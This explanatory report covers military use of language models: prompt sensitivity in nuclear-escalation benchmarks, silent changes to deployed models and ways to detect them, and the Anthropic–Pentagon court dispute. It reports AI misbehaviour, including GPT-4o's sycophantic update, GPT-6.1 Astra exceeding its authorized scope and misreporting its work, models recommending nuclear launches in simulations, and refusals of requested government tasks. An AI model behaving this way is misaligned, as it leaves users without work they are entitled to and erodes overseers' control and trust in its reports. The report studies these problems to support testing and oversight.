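*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, comes closest to a replication on newer models. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 9,514 prompts five times each at a temperature of 1. In the escalation scenarios, they chose among five options ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

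All five answers agreed on 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25 percent. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. The researchers shuffled the options before every run, so the inputs weren't strictly identical. The models only slightly favored particular positions in the list, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from random sampling.

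Jensen and colleagues added sentences stating that the crisis threatened the country's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. These additions increased the share of nuclear answers by 4 to 8 percentage points in three models and had no significant effect on the other five. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged across models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sound, since nuclear doctrines differ. The study didn't test paraphrases. It also can't show whether models have become more consistent since 2024, because agreement on a multiple-choice answer can't be compared directly with similarity between paragraphs.

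Translation can have a larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of 30 runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most or nearly all runs in every language and showed no such effect. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, and in the game launching guaranteed victory. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis, but they show that translating a prompt can greatly change a model's recommendation.

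Telling the model which language to reason in also changed the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs in the scenario where its side was already winning. When Touchent added a line telling it to do all its reasoning in English, the figure rose to 93 percent. An administrator could easily add such a line to a system prompt for tidiness without realizing that it could affect the use of force.

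Context can matter as much as wording in longer simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models. According to Touchent, it found that the way a game presented time turned GPT-5.2 from "a pacifist to a nuclear hawk". A deadline can be a good reason to decide differently, so this result isn't evidence of a mistake.

### What varies in the field

An acceptance test usually keeps the prompt and its surroundings fixed so that the results are comparable. In daily use, several things change:

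- Units write in different styles. One sends full sentences and another sends fragments.
- Abbreviations, typos and missing words become more common when people are tired or in a hurry.
- Reports from allies and local sources arrive in translation, and two translators rarely choose the same words.
- Many tools search a document store and place the results before the user's question. The number, length and order of those documents can change whenever somebody files a new report.
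- A chat tool usually sends the earlier conversation along with each new question, so the same question at the start and end of a shift is a different input.
- Administrators edit the system prompt, which is also a change of version.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt, but that their sensitivity has shifted to other things, including the structure of the conversation, the requested output format and the available tools. The system prompt has a particularly large effect on agents. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often six models used their tools safely under different system prompts. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent, and Claude's from 74 to 95 percent. Some of those prompts openly encouraged tool use, so some change was to be expected, but an administrator who added such encouragement to make an agent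 more helpful might not expect such a large change.

A test score applies only to reports written in a mix of styles similar to the test set's. In the sorting tool's test, suppose that 467 of the 500 archived reports were in full sentences and 33 were terse. The model got 444 of the first group right (95 percent) and 26 of the second (79 percent), for a total of 470, or 94 percent. If half the reports in an operation are terse, the expected accuracy falls to 87 percent, even though the model hasn't changed and would still score 94 percent on the original test.

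Adding paraphrases to the test helps only with the kinds of rewording the testers think of. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog or a watercolor left out in the rain. It found no reliable shift in four models across 262 reworded prompts, but warns that this doesn't rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid phrasings that are new to them. For small models that narrowly miss the required standard on a task, *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) advises certifying reliability across several phrasings, because a score from a single prompt is fragile.

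A headquarters can also narrow the range of inputs. It could require a standard form for spot reports, expand abbreviations with a fixed list and state every probability as a chance of success. Zhang and colleagues' result from standardizing probabilities suggests that this could work well where staff know which kind of wording causes trouble. It also makes the tool more like conventional software with fixed-format messages. But people must then fill in forms under pressure, and much of a language model's appeal is that it accepts whatever they write.

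### Whether people are any steadier

Defenders of these tools can reply that wording sways people too. Psychologists have long known that people judge the same odds differently depending on whether they are described as a gain or a loss, and Zhang and colleagues built their test on that finding. Two officers may also give different advice on the same crisis. Neither Shrivastava and colleagues nor Jensen and colleagues collected human answers, so their results can't show that a human staff would be more consistent than the models.

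The reply is a weaker reason to accept the tool without further testing. Officers have different habits and training, so a phrase that misleads one may not mislead the colleague who checks the work. If every desk uses the same model, the phrase tends to push all the answers in the same direction. An officer who finds a report ambiguous can also call the patrol, whereas a sorting tool usually assigns a label.

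People and models are also sensitive to different things, so a supervisor's experience of what confuses a subordinate is a poor guide to what will confuse a model. Few officers would change their advice because of stray quotation marks, but in the tests by Romanou and colleagues these were among the changes that most altered the ranking of open models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work in which even strong models did much worse on their least favorable wordings, which were often hard to predict.

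Models do have one advantage over officers, because testers can question them far more thoroughly. Jensen and colleagues, for example, collected about 380,000 answers. A staff with enough access could test its own model for weak points in the same way before relying on it, but the findings would apply only to the version tested.

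## How a model changes after it has been tested

Once a staff knows its model's weak points, it needs to know whether it is still using the same model. The name on the screen doesn't reliably show this, because a vendor can change the weights or the software around them without changing the name.

Vendors use two kinds of model name. A snapshot always refers to one fixed set of weights and often includes a date. An alias is a name that the vendor can point at newer weights. A snapshot fixes only the weights, so the rest of the serving stack can still change. A change is silent if nobody tells the user or if the version name stays the same. The following table sorts changes by which part of the system changes.

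| What changes | Who makes the change | Does the version name show it? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under a new name | The vendor releases the model, and the customer or an integrator switches to it | Yes | Change any answer, with gains on some tasks and losses on others |
| New weights under an old alias | The vendor | No | The same, without warning |
| Same weights with a new number format, chips or code | Whoever runs the servers | No | Tip close decisions, or corrupt the text if the code has a fault |
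| New system prompt, settings, filter or document store | The vendor, an integrator or the unit's own staff | No | Change the length, tone and quality of answers, what the model refuses, and the facts it works from |
| A router that sends requests to different models | The vendor or a company in between | Only if the response or the log names the model that answered | Give some requests to a weaker or simply different model |

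Most documented cases come from commercial services, where many users can notice a fault and vendors sometimes publish an explanation. Versions for armed forces may change on a different schedule, but all five kinds of change can happen to them too.

### New weights under an old name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and did better on questions that require several steps. Both models made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code, which matters if other software has to read the output.

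Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability. GPT-4's score of 51 percent is consistent with their view. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50 percent on a test where half the numbers are prime, so the update may have changed GPT-4's default answer without affecting its arithmetic. For a headquarters, the distinction mainly affects how to fix the tool. If an update makes the sorting tool mark nearly every report routine, staff will miss urgent ones either way, but a new prompt may restore the tool's performance if the model still has the ability.

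*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a later case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The paper cautions that neither this study nor similar ones report the smallest change their measurements can detect.

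On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out new weights for GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, it began to restore the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with the changed system prompt, and the old weights again.

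OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update had also passed the company's tests, with good scores on fixed test sets and approval from the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The headquarters' 500 reports would probably not have revealed the problem either. A model that agrees too readily with its user may sort reports as well as before and still tell a commander that a weak plan is sound.

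The company's early explanation was that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. One change rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up. A reviewer who approves changes one at a time could miss this kind of interaction.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, but it still uses model aliases. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers with special permission to do cybersecurity work that the model behind an alias can change and depends on their approved access. Two offices that enter the same alias may therefore reach different models.

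### A newer model can be worse at what matters

When a new version has a new name, customers at least know that the model has changed, but it may still be worse in some respects. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at completing complex tasks in internal tests but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

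GPT-6.1 Astra was less reliable than its predecessor at reporting its own work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on communicating with users about its work.

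The gains and losses may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an improvement on "model laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult, and a trade-off between persistence and unauthorized behavior. A more persistent agent gets past more obstacles, including some limits set on purpose.

GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have looked like an improvement in an acceptance test that counted only completed tasks. Before a staff lets an agent query databases or submit supply requests, the staff also needs to measure how often the agent exceeds its instructions. To check the agent's reports, the staff needs an independent log of what the agent did.

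The public evidence is limited to press accounts of what OpenAI told one newspaper, without scores. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI caught this regression before release, whereas the GPT-4o update reached the public.

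### The same weights on faulty code

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure Anthropic uses to run Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to infrastructure alone, so no change in weights or model name would have alerted customers.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. On August 25, it installed a faulty configuration on servers with Google chips. The fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two models until August 28 and a third until September 2.

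A different fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic had first noticed it in December 2024, in requests at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers installed a workaround, then replaced it in late August 2025 with what they believed was a proper repair. But the workaround had been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. After the change, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

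The fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An acceptance test on a lightly loaded server might never produce the batch size that triggers such a fault.

The remaining fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests when it began on August 5. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in the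 same conversation were likely to go there too.

The share varied by supplier. It peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. A military buyer that tests a model through one supplier and uses it through another may miss a fault of this kind, even if both supply the same weights.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems users reported, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company received complaints in early August but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred. A vendor's engineers would presumably have even less access on a classified network.

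### Prompts, settings and filters

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode from spring 2026. This time the changes were in the product built around the models. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic announced the change in the program. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that the answers had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

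On March 26, Anthropic installed code that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program also delete reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

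On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and the company withdrew the line on April 20.

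The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no clear pattern. Users again noticed the decline before the vendor's tests detected it. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

A unit can cause such changes itself, for instance when a clerk replaces the list of enemy formations that a tool searches before it answers. This would not change the model's version number.

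Vendors can also alter answers on particular subjects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its 319-page safety document disclosed that the company would weaken the model's answers to requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the methods included rewriting the prompt and using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations while it runs.

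Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours after protests from researchers. Flagged requests now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explains that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for gaps, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. It adds that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

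This restriction was in place from the launch and did not concern military work. But a vendor could add a similar restriction to a model after a customer had tested it, and ordinary testing would probably miss it. If it affected 0.03 percent of requests, a random sample of 500 would include an affected request only about one time in seven. To find it, testers would have to ask about the affected subject and then recognize that a plausible answer was worse than it should be.

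### Routers

A router can make the choice of model depend on the request. OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex has monitors that look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that the monitors may also flag legitimate security work or requests unrelated to security. At first, only a test version of the command-line program notified users of a switch. The request logs also show which model answered.

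Anthropic leaves more of the choice to its customers. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, when a filter declines a request, another model answers only if the customer has arranged this. A customer can name up to three replacement models that it has already tested, or accept Anthropic's default, which may change as the company revises its recommendations. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the replacement for about an hour. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this, so the original model may start answering again at any point.

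Military work could often trigger such filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it set up the fallback to Opus 4.8 for every topic in biology and cybersecurity and warned that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger the fallback. On the commercial service, an officer who asked about malware on a logistics network would probably have got an answer from Opus 4.8, while a colleague who asked about fuel stocks got one from Fable 5. A test of Fable 5 on logistics questions would not cover the first officer's answer.

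Intermediaries also reroute requests. On July 20, 2026, the programming platform GitHub (2026) reported that it was automatically rerouting traffic while a supplier was returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex. Such rerouting might only move requests to another host of the same model, but that host would have a different serving stack.

### How a user can detect a silent change

A user can detect some routing by recording the model name returned with each response. The user needs access to the response data or the logs, and any integrator between the user and the vendor must pass the name on. This method also relies on the vendor's labels, which would not have revealed Anthropic's faults of 2025 or the hidden limits in Fable 5.

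Beyond that, a user has to look at the model's behavior. The simplest method is to ask a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with the original ones. This needs only ordinary access, but the results are hard to interpret because even an unchanged model sometimes answers the same question differently. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases when they asked again. At those rates, 14 to 35 of the headquarters' 500 labels would change without any update. The update in that example changed 40, which the staff could mistake for chance if they had never measured how often the tool's labels change without one.

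Fixed questions also miss any change they don't cover. A dishonest host could recognize them and send them to the genuine model, while sending all other requests to a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A vendor with a military contract would risk a great deal by doing this, but a staff can still guard against it by keeping its questions secret and regularly adding new ones.

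Asking a model what it is gives little information. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models' answers could correctly give their family and developer, but were correct less than 5 percent of the time about details such as size. A system prompt could also make models identify themselves as a different company's model. Classifiers trained to recognize a model by its style do better on large differences. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, a classifier distinguished different models with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80 percent. When Cai and colleagues used the method to distinguish models from copies with weights rounded to fewer bits, its accuracy was about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

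A statistical comparison of many answers can detect subtler changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took repeated samples from a reference version and from the service under test. They then measured the distance between the two sets with a formula called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference version, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The function k counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. D is large if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

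Suppose the old sorting tool marks a borderline report urgent 50 percent of the time and the new one does so 70 percent of the time. With one-word labels, k is 1 if two labels match and 0 otherwise. Two labels from the old version match 50 percent of the time, and two from the new version match 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A label from the old version matches one from the new version 50 percent of the time. D is then 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If both versions chose "urgent" equally often, D would be zero.

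Chance alone makes D differ from zero in a limited sample. An auditor can allow for this by pooling all the answers, dividing them at random into two groups many times, and calculating D for each division. If fewer than 5 percent of the random divisions give a D at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test by having models continue 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia. With an average of ten answers per excerpt, the test detected a range of changes, including rounded weights, with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected a switch between unrelated models, but detected only about three-quarters of the switches between closely related Llama models.

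Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than they would have if the host had substituted another model. Each check cost less than a dollar.

The test needs a reference sample generated with the same sampling settings as the outputs being checked. If the vendor keeps its weights secret, the customer can use answers saved earlier from the same service. The staff has to collect these answers during acceptance testing, because the old version may no longer be available when somebody suspects a change. A positive result shows only that the outputs differ, so the staff still has to find out whether the new version sorts reports better or worse.

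Cai and colleagues got much weaker results with the same type of test. For smaller models with weights rounded to eight bits, it caught fewer than 20 percent of the substitutions. The median that Gao and colleagues report combines several models and several kinds of change, so such failures may not show in it. Detection is even harder if a router sends only some requests to a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this with a test also meant to estimate the share of substituted requests.

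Tests designed to catch fraud may miss changes that matter to a military user. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 percent of model substitutions and 61 percent of switches between minimal and high reasoning effort, but only 8 percent of small changes in temperature. The paper treats the low rate for temperature as an advantage, since an honest vendor may adjust its settings, but a military staff that approved a particular temperature would want to know if it changed.

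An agent's choice of tools can serve as its fingerprint. *AgentProv* (2026) gives an agent fixed situations and records which tool it picks in each. With enough samples, the method can detect any difference in how often the agent picks each tool in those situations. It cannot detect a change that affects only other situations, or only what the agent writes.

Token probabilities contain more information than the finished text. If the probability of "hostile" rises from 52 to 60 percent, an auditor who can see the probabilities will notice at once, while one who sees only the labels will need many samples. Cai and colleagues found that comparing probabilities gives stronger assurance where it is possible, but often it isn't possible. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's and Amazon's returned none. An auditor must also allow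 for rounding, which can move the probabilities by a few points even if the weights haven't changed.

If the weights are public, an auditor does not need the service's probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a copy on the auditor's own machine. The copy's probabilities show how likely the service was to choose each token. If both run the same model, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the copy's ranking. A military user cannot run this test on a model whose weights the vendor keeps secret.

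A cryptographic hash, a file fingerprint used in ordinary configuration control, is the most reliable way for a user who has the files to check that the weights have not changed. But a hash of the weights would have stayed the same through all three of Anthropic's faults in 2025. A unit that runs its own model can also hash the serving program, the settings and the system prompt, and record which chips it uses. It still needs to confirm that the server has loaded the files it checked.

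A remote user has to trust the host about which model is running, unless the hardware can prove it. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify to an outsider which software is running inside them. These take less computation than purely mathematical proofs, but they require particular hardware, and the host has to agree to use it.

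## Who can change a model on a military network, and how often models are replaced

Vendors and officials rarely disclose who hosts a model on a military network or what its vendor can still do to it. Claude is the best-documented exception. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in court over whether the company could alter a model that the armed forces were already using.

### The dispute over Claude

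The contract dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He did so in March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on August 27. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other on September 25.

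### What a vendor can do to a copy it has handed over

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's case in a memorandum of March 2. Lin quotes it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also feared hidden biases or backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party."

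If Michael was right, no acceptance test of Claude could be relied on for long, because the vendor could change the model's behavior at any time after the test.

Anthropic replied in sworn statements that its role in a deployment ends once it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. It said it cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see what users type. The copy is static, so it doesn't degrade or change by itself. Nobody can patch it like ordinary software, so to change it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

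The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use. They check its security, and they give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it answers questions and requests that arise from them.

The government offered no evidence against this account. Lin found nothing in its record that described, even in outline, how Anthropic could technically disable or affect Claude during an operation. By the time she ruled, government lawyers had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, mainly because she concluded that officials had punished the company for publicly criticizing them.

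Her findings are the best public evidence that a vendor cannot change a model's weights remotely after handing them over. They rely on Anthropic's description, which no independent engineer checked for the court. But the opposing party was the department that uses the systems, and it had good reason to contradict the description if it could.

A static model doesn't drift in Michael's sense, because it doesn't learn from the reports it reads. Its accuracy can still fall if the reports change, as the sorting tool's did when more of the messages became terse. Staff who notice the decline might wrongly suspect the vendor of causing it.

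Even when a model's weights are static, the rest of the serving stack can change. According to Lin's order, one part of that stack in Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, is a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block or alter an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so Anthropic cannot use the monitor to interfere. These limits don't stop the organization that runs the servers from editing the system prompt, moving the model to other chips or installing a different model.

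Contractors do replace models. After the February order, one of Anthropic's partners switched from Claude to a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. That was civilian work, and the agency may well have known about the switch. Still, a company between the vendor and the user decided to change models, and no restriction on Anthropic's access would have prevented it.

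### Behavior trained in before delivery

In the California case, the government's lawyers fell back on a different argument, that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. On this theory, the model would already be compromised when it was delivered.

Configuration control cannot detect tampering that happens before a model is tested, because the tested and fielded files would be identical. Only testing could reveal it, and only if the testers asked about the affected subject. The hidden limits in the commercial model Claude Fable 5 showed that such tampering is technically possible. Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why testing before deployment would not be enough to identify drift or hidden biases. The fear of tampering also applies to every other vendor that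 trains a model in private, including those replacing Anthropic.

How Anthropic trains Claude before delivery was central to the D.C. Circuit's decision. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, under which a supply chain risk includes the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the law requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

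According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a similar passage about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

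In Lauren Kahn's account from March, Claude had no connection to weapons. This suggests that "fail to engage" would mean something like a planning tool refusing to rank targets while officers wait for the list, which could disrupt an operation even though no weapon failed to fire.

Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was a purely contractual limit that the company could not enforce by technical means. Her finding concerns a model already delivered to the Pentagon, while Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might train into a model before delivery, so the two do not conflict. The next version of Claude Gov could refuse a task that the current one performs, even if Anthropic never changed the deployed copy.

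The majority had two pieces of evidence that this might matter in practice. Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which Anthropic's court filings linked to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin's record is less alarming on that operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use, but Michael identified no step the company took to stop it. Dario Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

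None of this involves a silent change. Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly, and the majority's ruling against the company didn't depend on any secrecy. The ruling gives legal support to the Pentagon's concern about what a vendor trains into a model, but it is little evidence that a vendor has secretly altered one.

Secrecy would matter more under the dissent's reading. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". On that reading, the law presumably would not cover a vendor that announced a new restriction, but it might cover one that hid the restriction to deceive the buyer.

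National Law Review warns that, under the majority's reading, any developer able to push an ordinary software update could count as a supply chain risk, since the update might "manipulate" the product. If courts accept that view, the Pentagon could exclude a vendor merely for being able to make a silent change. This would give officials leverage in negotiations, but it would not oblige the vendor to tell them about a particular update.

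The ruling may not last, since Anthropic asked the panel or the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would deal mainly with the law and the Constitution, so it would probably not change the evidence about static models.

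### The wrong version of Claude

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this happened because the CDC was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

Claude Gov and the commercial version of Claude behave differently. The commercial version has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov's monitor only records scores. Claude Gov's usage policy also allows work that the commercial policy restricts, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. An agency that had read a favorable evaluation of Claude Gov would have learned little about how the commercial model would respond to its staff.

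The incident was a failure to identify the component, as with the sorting tool, whose baseline listed only a product name. An inventory entry of "Claude" matches either version. Users got a model that was unsuitable for their work without any vendor having to change anything.

Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The repair changed how a service already in use responded, so an agency that had tested the service beforehand would have needed to test it again.

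### Models that run as a hosted service

Lin's findings may not apply to GenAI.mil, because they describe copies of Claude that Anthropic had delivered to another party, and Claude was not among the portal's models. Negotiations over adding it had led to the lawsuit.

A vendor's access to its deployed model depends more on whether the vendor operates the servers than on whether the model runs in a cloud. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Outside cloud providers helped to test Claude, but Anthropic could not reach the deployed copies. Google both trains Gemini and sells cloud hosting, so it might be able to reach the copies of Gemini on GenAI.mil.

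GenAI.mil's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, but that clearance doesn't show whether a vendor can access its model after deployment. Claude obtained the same clearance in June 2025, so the clearance is compatible with a vendor having no access, and it may also be compatible with a vendor having access.

It is unclear who installs new versions on GenAI.mil, whether the Pentagon evaluates them first as it did with Claude, or how much notice users get. A staff that uses the portal cannot infer from the court's findings that the department handles all of this well, though it may. Without an API, the staff also has few ways to check.

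A vendor can shut off a model on servers it operates. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all customers, three days after launching Fable 5. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, explains that the Commerce Department had ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic complied by shutting out everyone. These were commercial services, and the episode did not involve GenAI.mil. Anthropic could not have switched off a static copy on a closed network.

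The administrators of a shared portal can also remove a model quickly. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration told agencies that its USAi service would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked Claude immediately. Both removals resulted from a government decision rather than a technical change by the vendor, and users knew about them. If an administrator instead replaced one version with another under the same menu entry, users would be less likely to notice.

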